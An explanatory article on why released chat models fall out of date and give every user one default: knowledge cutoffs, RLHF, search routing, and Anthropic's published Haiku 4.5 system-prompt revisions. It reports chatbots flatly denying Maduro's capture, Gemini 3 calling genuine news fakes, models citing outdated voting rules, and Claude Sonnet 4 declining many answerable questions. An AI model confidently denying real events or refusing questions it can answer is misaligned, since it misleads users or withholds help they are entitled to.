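# Fixed AI models after release: outdated behaviour and one default for every user

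## What is fixed in a released model, and what can still change

A chat assistant such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude runs on a large language model, a program that a company trains on an enormous amount of text and then releases to the public. Training determines most of what the assistant can tell people, what it refuses to do and what tone it takes. After the release, the core of the model does not change until the company releases another version. Meanwhile, new events happen, people change their views of what is proper, and users find uses that the assistant's makers did not plan for. Users also want different things, though they share the same model.

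Companies make up for this by connecting the model to web search, placing written instructions before each conversation, letting users add their own instructions, storing notes about earlier conversations, and retraining more often. Each remedy works on a different part of the system, so one that addresses outdated facts may not help a user who dislikes the assistant's manner.

The number of people affected has grown quickly. OpenAI reported 500 million weekly ChatGPT users at the end of March 2025, according to Digital Watch's *ChatGPT reaches 800 million weekly users as OpenAI’s value hits $500 billion*. Eighteen months later, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gave the figure as 1.2 billion. These users are spread across a handful of models that OpenAI runs side by side, but each model still serves a very large and mixed public.

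### How a company makes a chat model

A language model assigns probabilities to text. It takes the text so far as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words), predicts the next token, and repeats this step until it has a complete answer (Lambert, 2026, *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*). The model's weights, which are billions to trillions of numbers in a modern model, determine these predictions. Researchers also call the model a policy, a term from reinforcement learning, when they treat it as a rule that gives the probabilities of possible responses to any input.

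In pretraining, the first stage of training, the company feeds the model trillions of words and adjusts its weights a little at a time to improve its predictions. OpenAI stresses that the model learns relationships in the text and does not store the text as records, as a database would. This makes later correction awkward, because the weights contain no entry for a country's prime minister that an engineer could open and overwrite.

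A pretrained model can continue text, but it does not yet behave like an assistant. Post-training shapes its answers, refusals and tone. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook, divides post-training into three methods. Instruction fine-tuning teaches the model the format of request and answer. Preference fine-tuning makes it more likely to give responses people prefer, and mostly affects style. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the newest method, trains the model on problems, such as those in mathematics, whose answers a program can check.

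The best-known form of preference fine-tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of the method's weaknesses, set it out in three steps:

1. The company collects feedback. Typically a person sees two responses to the same request and picks the better one.
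2. The company trains a reward model on these choices. The reward model is a separate model that takes a response and gives it a score, and training adjusts it until its scores reproduce the human choices as closely as possible.
3. The company trains the policy against the reward model. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the training process changes the weights so that high-scoring responses become more probable.

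In the usual version of step 2, the scores r(A) and r(B) of two responses translate into a predicted chance that a person will prefer A:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give 50%, and a one-point lead gives about 73%. In step 3, training adjusts the weights to maximise the average score, minus a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Casper and colleagues note that without this penalty, language models often learn to produce nonsense, because the reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgement.

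Most people who compare responses are paid to do so. In the textbook chapter *Preference Data*, Lambert reports that professional workforces generate the data for the most popular models. A typical contract with a data vendor might run for six weeks, with weekly deliveries, and half a million dollars counts as a small contract. Raters often mark how strongly they prefer a response on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers commonly reduce this to better or worse before they train the reward model. Chat apps also collect comparisons and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from ordinary users. Some companies train later models on this feedback, and others use it only to compare models.

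Each stage of training produces a checkpoint, a saved version of the weights. A release makes one checkpoint available to the public.

### Constant between releases

Using a released model doesn't change its weights. If a user corrects an error, the next answer may well be better because the correction is now part of the text that the model reads. Another user who later asks the same question gets an answer from the same weights, quite possibly with the same error. A thumbs-down doesn't change the released model either, and at most affects a later version.

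Anthropic guarantees this constancy to businesses that build on its models. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* states that each model ID, such as claude-opus-5, refers to one set of weights for as long as the ID exists, and that an updated version gets a new ID. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the documentation of a leading model from September 2026, describes "snapshots" that serve the same purpose. Customers who have tested a product with one version generally do not want the model's behaviour to change afterwards.

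The word "frozen", which people often use for such a model, is accurate only between releases. According to its documentation, Anthropic released *Claude Fable 5* on 9 June 2026 and its successor, *Claude Fable 5.1*, twelve weeks later, on 1 September.

A customer may see small changes even when the weights stay the same. Some older model names, such as claude-sonnet-4-5, are aliases that point to the most recent dated version of that model. Anthropic also updates the systems around the weights, including the router that directs requests, the classifiers that screen for unsafe material and the sampling step that picks a token from the model's probabilities. The company describes the resulting differences as occasional and minor.

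### The layers around the weights

The larger changes come through the context, which is all the text that a model reads before it answers. A policy gives different responses to different inputs, so anyone who can add to the context can alter the assistant's behaviour without touching the weights. Several parties can do so:

| Layer | Who controls it | How fast it can change | Whom a change reaches |
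| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | The developer | Weeks to months, with a new release | Everyone who uses the new version |
| System prompt | The developer in its own apps; elsewhere the operator, a business that builds a product on the model | Within a day, since it is only text | Everyone who uses that app |
| Web search | The developer provides it; an operator, administrator or user can often switch it off | As fast as websites publish and the search tool finds the pages | The conversation in which a search takes place |
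| Custom instructions | The user | Within minutes | That user's later conversations |
| Memory | The app compiles it from past conversations; the user can usually edit or delete it | After any conversation | That user's later conversations |
| The conversation | The user, with each message | At once | That conversation |

The system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before every conversation, is the quickest way for a company to change the assistant for everybody. In the Claude apps, it supplies current information and encourages certain behaviour, such as discussing topics factually, and Anthropic revises it periodically, according to the company's *System prompts*. The revisions do not apply to businesses that use the model through its programming interface (API). For its current models, Anthropic publishes only the version of the core prompt that it uses in some chats with web search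 off.

Web search can supply facts from the same day, but only where it is enabled. Anthropic's *Models overview* mentions that an administrator at a company using Claude can disable it. Where search is available, the model often has to request it, and its tendency to do so comes from training. The weights therefore still influence whether the model receives new information and how it interprets that information. Lack of space is rarely the obstacle, since the context window of GPT-6 Astra holds about a million tokens, enough for several long novels.

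Custom instructions are notes that a user writes once ("answer briefly", "I am a nurse") and the app adds to each later conversation. Memory similarly adds summaries or details from what the user said before. Both are forms of personalisation because they make the same weights answer users differently. Neither lets a user change the model's answers for anyone else. If a million people each correct the same mistake in their own conversations, new users will still encounter it unless the company acts on it.

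### The age of a model's knowledge

Companies publish a knowledge cutoff for each model, the date after which it has little or no training data. The age of the knowledge in the weights follows by subtraction:

age of knowledge = date of use − knowledge cutoff

A model's knowledge is always somewhat old at release, because post-training and testing take time. OpenAI gives 30 April 2026 as the cutoff for GPT-6 Astra, and LLM Reference's *GPT-6 Models by OpenAI* gives 3 September as the date the company introduced it. The model's knowledge was therefore four months old on the first day and seven months old by early December. Claude Fable 5 had a January 2026 cutoff and was more than four months behind when it was released in June. Claude Fable 5.1 had a June 2026 cutoff and was about two months behind at release.

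The knowledge in a model's weights keeps getting older for as long as people use the model. Anthropic has committed not to retire Claude Fable 5 before 9 June 2027. If a business is still using it on that date, twelve months after release, the knowledge in the model's weights will be more than sixteen months old.

A new version of a model can behave differently without having newer knowledge. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists training data up to January 2026 for Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic also gives the same date, June 2026, for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.2.

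Training text also tends to cover the last weeks before a cutoff thinly, because people go on writing about an event for months or years. Anthropic publishes a "reliable knowledge cutoff" separately from the date its training data ends. The two dates can differ, though they are the same for Claude Fable 5.

A model's pretraining text ends before its release, so the text contains no reports of that release. Anthropic supplies the missing information in the system prompt, which describes the company's current models and products.

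### Facts, norms and differences between people

Staleness is the gap between the information and norms encoded in a fixed model's weights and what is true or accepted when someone uses it. The simplest kind concerns facts. A question about who holds an office has the same correct answer for every user, and someone has usually published it. Web search can supply that answer without any change to the weights.

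Norms are harder to update. What counts as a respectful term, a responsible answer to a medical question or a reasonable refusal can change over a few years, and no single web page gives the current standard. The knowledge cutoff is also a poor guide to how current a model's norms are, because they come partly from pretraining text but also from the company's guidelines and raters' judgements in post-training. Companies do not usually publish the dates of those guidelines and judgements. Casper and colleagues observed that human preferences depend on context and change over time, but the examples used to train the reward model may not reflect either.

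A released model also has the same default behaviour for every user, which is what it does when neither the operator nor the user has asked for anything else. If one user wants two blunt lines and another wants a patient explanation, both get the same default. Retraining the model every night on newer data would not fix this, because the two users would still want different things.

Casper and colleagues traced the difficulty to how RLHF worked in 2023. The standard mathematics assumed a single human whose wishes fit a single reward function, though the feedback came from many people. In studies from 2020 to 2022, raters agreed with one another, or with the researchers, on 63% to 77% of judgements, while choosing at random between two responses would have produced 50% agreement. The equations treated disagreement as random noise, so a rater with unusual preferences looked the same as one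 who had made a mistake, and "the majority wins" when preferences differed.

Those agreement rates do not measure how much of the disagreement was about values. The same survey lists haste and inattention among the causes of rater error, and pay per item encourages both. A reward model trained only on pooled choices cannot separate these causes. If seven raters in ten firmly prefer one response and three firmly prefer the other, the record looks the same as if all ten had hesitated and leaned slightly toward the first.

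Recruiting more representative raters would only partly solve the problem. OpenAI had reported that about half of its raters were Filipino or Bangladeshi and about half were between 25 and 34 years old, so they did not represent the people who now use ChatGPT. Casper and colleagues classed the choice of representative raters as a tractable problem, which better practice within RLHF could address, but they classed the single reward function as a fundamental one, which RLHF could not fully overcome. A more representative panel changes which majority's preferences prevail, but the reward model still gives each response a single score for all users.

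That diagnosis describes the methods of its time. The survey already mentioned algorithms that model raters separately or tune a model to one person, and developers now also use feedback from AI models, though Lambert says the proportions are unknown for the latest systems. Custom instructions and memory now give users some control over the answers they get, but a person opening an assistant for the first time has neither and gets the default the company chose.

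## January 2026: chatbots asked about the capture of Nicolás Maduro

Early on 3 January 2026, US forces attacked Venezuela, captured its president, Nicolás Maduro, and flew him out of the country. President Donald Trump announced the operation on social media hours after the attack (Fortune, 2026). That same day, the technology magazine WIRED put one question about the capture to the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini, and to Perplexity, a chatbot whose maker promises real-time content from the web.

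ChatGPT replied, "The United States has not invaded Venezuela, and Nicolás Maduro has not been captured," according to *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), a CJR article by the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University. Perplexity called the question's premise unsupported, described Maduro as president "as of late 2025", and added that claims to the contrary "likely originate from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios rather than factual events". Claude balked at first, then searched the web. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, whom WIRED had asked to explain the failures of ChatGPT and Perplexity, wrote in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* (2026) that Claude and Google's chatbot had not mishandled the news.

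The version of ChatGPT in the test had a knowledge cutoff of September 2024, about fifteen months earlier. Even if OpenAI had finished training the model on 2 January, its weights would have contained nothing about the raid. More frequent retraining shortens the delay before a model's weights include an event, but when the event is only a few hours old, the model can get information about it only from text in its context. More recent training data might at most have made the news seem less implausible, because the raid followed months of intense US pressure on Maduro's government.

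### Why a model denies what it cannot know

A person who had heard no news for fifteen months would probably say they didn't know. A language model produces a reply that its weights make probable, and the weights do not distinguish an event that never happened from one that happened after training, because neither appears in the training text. That text contains many passages in which Maduro is president, and presumably many false rumours about public figures along with their debunking. A correction is therefore a likely reply to a startling claim about a head of state. This is an inference from how training works, not a measurement of ChatGPT.

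The form of a question can also lead a chatbot to deny that an event happened. On 5 November 2025 a blogger at abernathyroad asked ChatGPT when Dick Cheney, the former US vice-president, had died. ChatGPT answered that Cheney was alive and attributed reports of his death to viral posts and memes. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example, in which a model asked for the date of the boxer George Foreman's death in March 2025 may reply that he is still alive. Such questions assume the event happened, but the model's training text supplies an answer that contradicts it. A question about who won last week's match has no such outdated answer, so the model is more likely to say it doesn't know.

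Developers can train models to admit ignorance, but some have done so much more than others. Pęzik and colleagues, at the University of Lodz, had a language model, DeepSeek-V3, draft about 8,400 questions from news reports of 2021 to 2025. They checked the questions by hand, kept 1,713 about unpredictable events, roughly seven for each week, and asked several dozen models to answer them without web search. DeepSeek-V3 also scored each answer from 0 to 2 against a reference answer, and its scores agreed closely with those of two human annotators. The researchers used a statistical method to find when each model's scores dropped abruptly. They treated these drops as likely boundaries of the training data and counted how often each model declined to answer questions about later events.

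| Model | Cutoff stated by the developer | Cutoff the model gives when asked | Measured drops | Questions declined after the last drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 | 95% |
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 | 77% |
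| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 | 46% |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 | 32% |

Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model from Google, declined only 13% of questions about later events. All the models would probably decline less often in a chat app, because the test prompt told them to write "I don't know" if they did not know, and users rarely add that.

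Claude Sonnet 4 declined 29% of the questions about events before February 2023, a period that its training data covered. Grok 4 declined 6.5% of the questions about events before its own first drop, and scored higher. Some of Claude's refusals may have been justified, but a model trained to decline more often will usually give fewer correct answers too.

A model needs a rough estimate of both its training cutoff and today's date to reply that something may have happened since its training ended. The table shows that a model's estimate of its cutoff can be far off. When the researchers asked gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, for its cutoff, it gave a date almost three years earlier than the one OpenAI states. One likely reason is that much of a model's training text was written before the model existed and describes earlier models.

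The cutoff date a developer reports may not be a much better guide to what a model knows about a particular subject. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "effective cutoff" for the date up to which a model knows a given source, such as Wikipedia or the tax code. The paper found that this date often differed drastically from the reported one, for two reasons. Collections of web pages gathered in one year contain many pages from earlier years, and developers' attempts to remove duplicates miss many older copies. A model may therefore have been trained on many copies of an old tax rule and only one of the current version.

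Pęzik and colleagues also proposed that a model such as Claude Sonnet 4 has several partial cutoffs, one for each phase of training. Claude Sonnet 4's average score was 1.25 up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. The last drop is clear and fits Anthropic's stated date. The earlier one is harder to interpret, because at least eleven models from nine companies show a first drop in the same two weeks of February 2023, and nine companies are unlikely to have ended a phase of training at the same time. A simpler explanation would be something the models share, such as the same web text, or a change in the difficulty of the questions.

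Models also sometimes deny knowledge they have. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a model that denied knowing about anything from November 2023 onward, although its knowledge extended past its stated cutoff. A model's denial that it knows of an event is therefore weak evidence even about what it learned in training.

### A model's notion of the current date

Models are no more reliable about today's date. In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Gemini 3 before its public release, without an internet connection. Google had pretrained it on data only through 2024, and it denied that the year was 2025, as Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* recounts. Karpathy showed it news articles, images and Wikipedia entries. Gemini 3 replied that these were AI-generated fakes and listed the supposed giveaways, according to The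 Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*. It accepted the date only once it had access to live information. This is one user's anecdote, but it shows that a user can put true, recent text in the context and the model may still dismiss it as fake.

van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, offer a possible reason. The Stanford researchers measured two different things that one might call a model's current year. The declarative year is the one a model gives when someone asks for it. The associative year shows in its grammar. After the words "In 1960 there", a model will most likely continue with "was", and after "In 2040 there", with "will". The researchers defined the associative year as the point where the balance tips:

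associative year = the first year y for which P(past tense after "In y there") < P(present or future tense after "In y there")

Across thirteen models that had only been pretrained, the year implied by their output was on average about ten months from the end of the training data. The year the models stated when asked settled only in post-training, when they learned to answer questions from examples that contained dates.

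The researchers then tried to change both the stated year and the associative year. They put "The current year is ..." in the system prompt of a small open model they had trained to use such a line, and tested every year from 1900 to 2250. The model stated the right year in 94.6% of cases, but its associative year matched in only 1.7%. Qwen3.5-27B did best among the other models. It always stated the year correctly but shifted its grammar to match in only 53% of cases. Fine-tuning a model on examples with altered dates changed the stated year, but generally did not shift the grammar to match. Direct edits to the weights could change either year but not both at once.

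If a company puts today's date in the system prompt, a model can therefore answer "What year is it?" correctly and still write as though its training period were the present. It is reasonable to guess that this contributes to denials like ChatGPT's, but the Stanford group did not test that. Their models were also much smaller than those behind the leading chatbots.

*RealFactBench* (2025) tested how well models check claims and found that performance fell sharply on claims newer than the models' training data. The newer claims may have been harder for other reasons, but a model that has to label claims true or false without fresh information must rely mostly on what used to be true.

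### The decision whether to search

All of this applies to a model working from its weights alone, but ChatGPT could search the web in January 2026. WIRED still called the wrong answers "expected behavior", since a cutoff date limits what a model knows. Marcus agreed on the cause, calling pure language models "inevitably stuck in the past". The Tow Center disagreed. On 5 January, two days after the raid, its researchers gave ChatGPT WIRED's prompt, and ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is very unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center concluded that the wrong answers came from how ChatGPT decided whether to search.

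That decision comes early in the handling of a question. CJR's account of it, with some detail added from how such systems generally work, runs as follows:

1. The user sends a question, and the app combines it with the system prompt and the rest of the context.
2. A routing system, which may be a separate program or part of the model's own output, uses signals in the question and its context to judge whether the answer needs fresh information. Search costs computing power and makes the user wait, so companies do not run it for every question.
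3. If the routing system decides against a search, the model answers from its weights and whatever the context already holds.
4. If it decides in favour, the system sends a query to a search engine and adds text from the resulting pages to the context. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation.
5. The model writes its answer from the enlarged context, which it may still misread or distrust.

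The second step is circular when a language model makes the judgement, because the model relies on the same old weights. Who governs Venezuela looks like a question it can already answer, and a claim that looks false gives it little reason to check the news. Questions that do not mention time are harder still. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B whether a factory worker's blood lead level of 15 micrograms per decilitre called for action. The model applied older, looser American thresholds and did not mention that the EU had adopted exactly that level as its limit in February 2024. Nothing in the question would have prompted a routing system to look for a recent change.

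Routing can also fail for reasons unrelated to the date. Perplexity spokesperson Jesse Dwyer told WIRED that the company's system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". The system then used less computing power for the reply, which could therefore be based on old data. Companies do not publish their routing rules, so outsiders cannot check such explanations.

The single retest on 5 January is not enough to show why ChatGPT's answer improved. Marcus tried ChatGPT a couple of hours after hearing from WIRED and found that OpenAI had apparently already patched the problem. If OpenAI did intervene for this one event, the later success is little evidence of how the router had worked that morning. The router might instead have picked up signals that grew stronger as the story spread, or routed the question differently by chance.

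The other chatbots' answers that day better support the Tow Center's explanation. Claude's and Gemini's weights also contained nothing about the raid, yet both chatbots answered correctly. Old weights explain why ChatGPT answered falsely without searching, but not why it didn't search. Republic World (2026) put questions about the capture to ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Grok and likewise found most of them accurate, in results published on 5 January.

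Part of the disagreement is about who is responsible. OpenAI promises in its marketing that "ChatGPT will choose to search the Web based on what you ask", and CJR calls the failure to do so for a plain question about current events a product defect. WIRED advises users to remember that chatbots may be stuck in the past, but users cannot inspect the system and must guess when it has skipped the search. The Tow Center has the stronger argument, though it overlooks a second fault. Even without searching, ChatGPT could have avoided misleading anyone by saying that it could not confirm the report because its information ended in September 2024.

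The two faults combine in a simple way. Let s be the chance that the system searches, d the chance that the model gives a wrong answer without a search, and e the chance that it gives a wrong answer after one. Then:

chance of a wrong answer = (1 − s) × d + s × e

If s is 95%, d is 80% and e is 5% (invented values), the result is about 9%. Nearly half of that comes from the one question in twenty for which there was no search. A better router raises s, and training the model to admit ignorance lowers d. A notice about the event in the system prompt also lowers d, if someone at the company has written one.

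Patches for single events may not last or reach every user. *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot*, an April 2026 post on the blog In That Howling Infinite, reproduces a long argument with ChatGPT over whether the capture had happened. One conversation is not enough to tell how often the error still occurred.

### Voting rules and the limits of search

Elections provide more systematic evidence, because voting rules change often and officials publish the correct answers. In early 2024, election officials and researchers judged more than half of the answers from five models inaccurate. The companies have known of the problem for some time. ABC News' *Chatbots' inaccurate, misleading responses about U.S. elections* (2024) reported that Anthropic's Alex Sanderford responded that "our model is not trained frequently enough" to give real-time election information.

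Chatbots were still making such mistakes in 2026. Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of election answers from four leading chatbots, according to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). That figure does not separate outdated answers from other errors.

*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a report for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, counts outdated answers separately from other errors. In its June 2026 test, six models with web search switched on each answered fifteen ordinary voters' questions for each of ten US states. Of the 900 answers in English, 71% were accurate and complete and 16% were incomplete or unclear. The outright errors were split about evenly between outdated answers (6%) and answers that were wrong in some other way (6%).

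DeepSeek V4 Pro had the highest share of outdated answers, at 20%, and 36 of its answers treated 2025 as the current election cycle. GPT-5.5 did best overall, with 89% of its English answers accurate and complete. The authors chose states with recent rule changes or disputes and used programming interfaces to reach five of the six models, so voters using the ordinary apps in other states may have received better answers.

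Some of the errors look like the one WIRED found. Only about a third of the answers that cited no sources were complete, and in Spanish fewer than one in ten were. The researchers take the lack of sources as a sign that the model had probably not searched. In other cases the model evidently did search, but it did not help. Five of the six models told Arizona voters that they had five business days after the election to fix a mismatched signature on a postal ballot. That rule was outdated, and the limit for 2026 was five calendar days. With election day on Tuesday 3 November, a voter who trusted the chatbot would have thought the deadline was the 10th instead of the 8th.

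In Arizona the six models scored close together, and none scored above 70%. De la Fuente and colleagues suspect that current information was hard to find there. In Ohio the scores ranged from 30% to 83%, which suggests that some models used the available material much better than others. Each model answered each question only once, so the exact gaps between their scores are uncertain.

Answers about absentee voting in Minnesota show the problem of effective cutoffs again. Since 2024, any adult US citizen has been able to witness an absentee ballot there, but models often repeated the old rule that the witness must be a registered Minnesota voter or a notary. The change was about two years old by the time of the test, so some of the models had probably been trained on pages that described it, along with many more that gave the old rule. A web search can return those same outdated pages, so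 the authors also urge election officials to remove or archive the outdated pages and PDFs on their websites.

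## Claude Haiku 4.5: one model corrected through its system prompt

Web search helps only when the system runs a search, but a correction in the system prompt doesn't depend on one. Anthropic publishes core prompts for its Claude apps and keeps older versions online, so outsiders can follow how the corrections change over time while the model's weights stay the same. In April 2026 it was the only major AI lab to publish such prompts, as the programmer Simon Willison noted in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (2026).

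Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small, fast model with weights dated 1 October 2025, which Anthropic released two weeks later, on 15 October. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 system prompts* (2026) contains six versions of its prompt, the first from release day and the latest from 9 November 2026. All six give the model the same reliable knowledge cutoff, the end of January 2025. The age of its knowledge at each end is therefore:

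15 October 2025 − 31 January 2025 = about 8 months

9 November 2026 − 31 January 2025 = about 21 months

Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 on some text from as late as July 2025, but it defines the reliable cutoff as the date up to which a model's knowledge is most extensive and dependable. Anthropic uses the system prompt to instruct the model not to confirm or deny claims about anything after January 2025 unless it can search. Without search, the model should therefore avoid confirming or denying even claims about events from spring 2025, which its training may partly cover. But a model that follows this rule will not deny a real event, as ChatGPT did in January 2026 when it said Maduro had not been captured.

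### Six versions in thirteen months

The first version of the system prompt already included a correction, which states that Donald Trump defeated Kamala Harris in the 2024 election and took office on 20 January 2025. Both events fall before the model's cutoff, though the inauguration does so by only eleven days. The model should have learned about them in training, but perhaps not well enough to state them reliably.

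The same version listed Anthropic's models and products and added, "There are no other Anthropic products." Any such sentence becomes false with the next product launch. Anthropic published the first prompt for a new model, Claude Opus 4.5, on 24 November 2025, but Haiku 4.5's prompt did not mention that model until eight weeks later, on 18 January 2026. In the January version, Anthropic also replaced the claim that there were no other products with a statement that details might have changed since the last edit.

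The January version of the published prompt was still the newest when Willison looked at the page on 2 September 2026, according to *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (2026). By then Anthropic had released Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, Fable 5 and several other models, but Haiku 4.5's prompt, which was supposed to keep the model current, still listed Opus 4.5 among the most recent.

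Anthropic revised the prompt on 7 October 2026, the day it launched the model's successor, Claude Haiku 5.5. The revision roughly doubled the prompt's length. It added a notice about a suspension of two Claude models, a replacement for a closed helpline, a section on medicines for children, and much longer rules on self-harm, weapons and child safety. It still described Haiku 4.5 as the fastest model for quick questions. In the next version, on 23 October, Anthropic changed this to "a fast model" and added that Haiku 4.5 belonged to an earlier generation. Anthropic updated the list of models again on 9 November, the day it launched Fable 5.2, according to its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026).

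Two of these three revisions coincided with product launches, which suggests that Anthropic's release schedule influenced the timing more than events elsewhere did. The notice about the suspension fits this explanation. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to comply with US export controls, and restored it on 1 July. Anthropic added the notice to Haiku 4.5's published prompt fourteen weeks after that. In it, Anthropic writes that the model "knows about them only from this notice" and instructs the model to confirm the events if a user asks.

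None of the six versions mentions Maduro's capture, although Anthropic issued one of them fifteen days later. A company cannot put all news into a prompt, and most of what Anthropic chose to include concerns its own products. For events the prompt leaves out, the model has only the general rule to give the latest information it has and warn that things may have changed.

### Changes in the world and changes of judgement

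A rule that first appears in Haiku 4.5's prompt in October 2026 may be much older. Anthropic's published prompts for Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 and its *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) show that many of the October additions had appeared months earlier in the prompts of larger Claude models.

| Correction | First in Haiku 4.5's prompt | In other Claude prompts | What had changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
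| Result of the 2024 election and current president | 15 October 2025 | Also in Opus 4.6's, February 2026 | The world, shortly before the cutoff |
| Existence of Opus 4.5 | 18 January 2026 | In Opus 4.5's own, 24 November 2025 | The world |
| Replacement for a closed eating-disorder helpline | 7 October 2026 | In Opus 4.6's, 5 February 2026 | The world |
| Export-control suspension of June 2026 | 7 October 2026 | Not in Fable 5.1's, 1 September 2026 | The world |
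| No painful substitutes for self-harm | 7 October 2026 | In Opus 4.6's, 5 February 2026 | Anthropic's judgement |
| No precise diet or exercise targets for people with signs of an eating disorder | 7 October 2026 | In Opus 4.7's, 16 April 2026 | Anthropic's judgement |
| Children's doses only from the product label | 7 October 2026 | Not in Fable 5.1's, 1 September 2026 | Anthropic's judgement |

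The helpline instruction is a simple factual correction, although it appears among the rules on care. NEDA, the US National Eating Disorders Association, no longer runs the helpline that a model may have learned about in training, so Anthropic directs people to the National Alliance for Eating Disorders instead. A number that no longer works can harm someone who has just found the courage to ask for help. Yet Anthropic added this line to Haiku 4.5's prompt eight months after it appeared in Opus 4.6's, although it could have copied the short text in a day.

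The rule on self-harm is different because no fact had gone out of date. Some people advise those who want to hurt themselves to hold ice cubes or snap a rubber band against the skin instead. In February 2026 Anthropic instructed Opus 4.6 not to suggest such techniques, reasoning that they reinforce self-destructive behaviour. Fable 5.1's prompt, and later Haiku 4.5's, extended the ban to substitutes that imitate the look of self-harm. The prompts include this reasoning but no clinical guideline or date when professional opinion changed. Anthropic has begun working with the International Association for Suicide Prevention, which is gathering advice from clinicians and people with personal experience. The rule may reflect such advice or only the company's own view.

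Besides adding facts, Anthropic uses the system prompt to forbid the model to state any medicine dose for a child from memory or calculate one from the child's weight. The dose must come from the product's label, which the model can find through web search or the user can paste into the conversation. Adults who ask about their own medicine still get the standard dose.

Under this rule, when web search is off, the model gives parents a dose only if they paste in the label, and otherwise refers them to a pharmacist or doctor. That is probably the right choice for a small model that may misremember a number, though it is less convenient at night. Children's doses had not necessarily changed when Anthropic added the rule. Fable 5.1's prompt of 1 September lacks the rule, which could mean that Anthropic either adopted it later that month or trusted the larger model more.

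The prompts also show that the newest text does not always reflect a single current norm for all models. In September 2026 Anthropic told Fable 5.1 to refuse specific dosing advice on illegal drugs but allowed it to refer people to three harm-reduction websites. Five weeks later, it told Haiku 4.5 to generally refuse such advice even when the stated purpose was harm reduction, and named no websites. Both prompts allow life-saving information, such as the signs of an overdose. The difference might come from the models' abilities, separate drafting, or a change of mind, but it makes little sense to call one rule an outdated version of the other.

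Some prompt changes probably have legal causes. Fable 5.1's prompt contains a long new ban on reproducing song lyrics. Days earlier, news had broken that two music publishers were suing Anthropic over lyrics, and Willison doubted the timing was a coincidence. Haiku 4.5's published prompts from October and November do not contain the ban.

### How far norms in the weights lag behind

These histories show when Anthropic gave the model an instruction, but not how often Haiku 4.5 had recommended ice cubes before October 2026 or whether it stopped afterwards. Willison (2025), in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, compared system prompts to warning signs, which suggest that somebody once did something foolish, and proposed that a prompt can often be read as a list of the model's former habits. That is a good guess for a rule against particular overused words, but a rule on children's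 doses might just as well be a precaution.

The blood-lead question from Pęzik and colleagues is closer to a direct test of an outdated professional standard, but it was one question to one model, so we can't use it to estimate how common such errors are.

A proper measurement would start with professional guidelines that changed on known dates. Researchers would ask each model questions whose answers differ between the old and new versions, once with the system prompt and once without, and count how often the model followed the old version. They would also have to record the user's country, because a standard that is outdated in one place may still apply in another.

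Moral norms would be harder to test this way because they rarely change on a known date. Even if a model used an outdated term, a tester could not tell from the answer alone whether the training text, the raters or the company's guidelines were the cause, and each cause needs a different fix.

### Prompt text against trained habits

A system prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so each correction has to compete with what the model learned in training. The model can copy a fact, such as the name of the new helpline, straight from the prompt into its answer. To follow an instruction, such as a ban on certain advice, it must recognise that the instruction applies. Post-training has made the model more likely to follow instructions in the system prompt, but habits from training still affect every word of the answer. The instruction therefore makes the old response less likely, but the model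 can still produce it.

A simplified calculation shows why the same kind of instruction can work on one habit and fail on another. Let h be the chance of the habitual response without the instruction, and let c measure how strongly the instruction pushes against it. Then the chance h′ with the instruction satisfies:

ln(h′ / (1 − h′)) = ln(h / (1 − h)) − c

Suppose c is 4 (an invented value). The frequency of a habit that appears in 90% of answers then falls to about 14%, but that of one that appears in 99.9% falls only to about 95%. In a real model, the strength of the push also depends on the wording, the question and the rest of the conversation.

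In the Stanford experiments on dates, a line in the system prompt controlled the year that a small model stated, but the model's grammar rarely changed to match. The experiments tested only one kind of instruction, so they do not give a compliance rate for Haiku 4.5.

Anthropic's published safety tests do not fill this gap. Anthropic runs its evaluations of conversations about suicide and self-harm without the system prompt, to get a clearer view of the underlying model. This makes sense if the aim is to improve training, but these tests do not measure how much the prompt adds.

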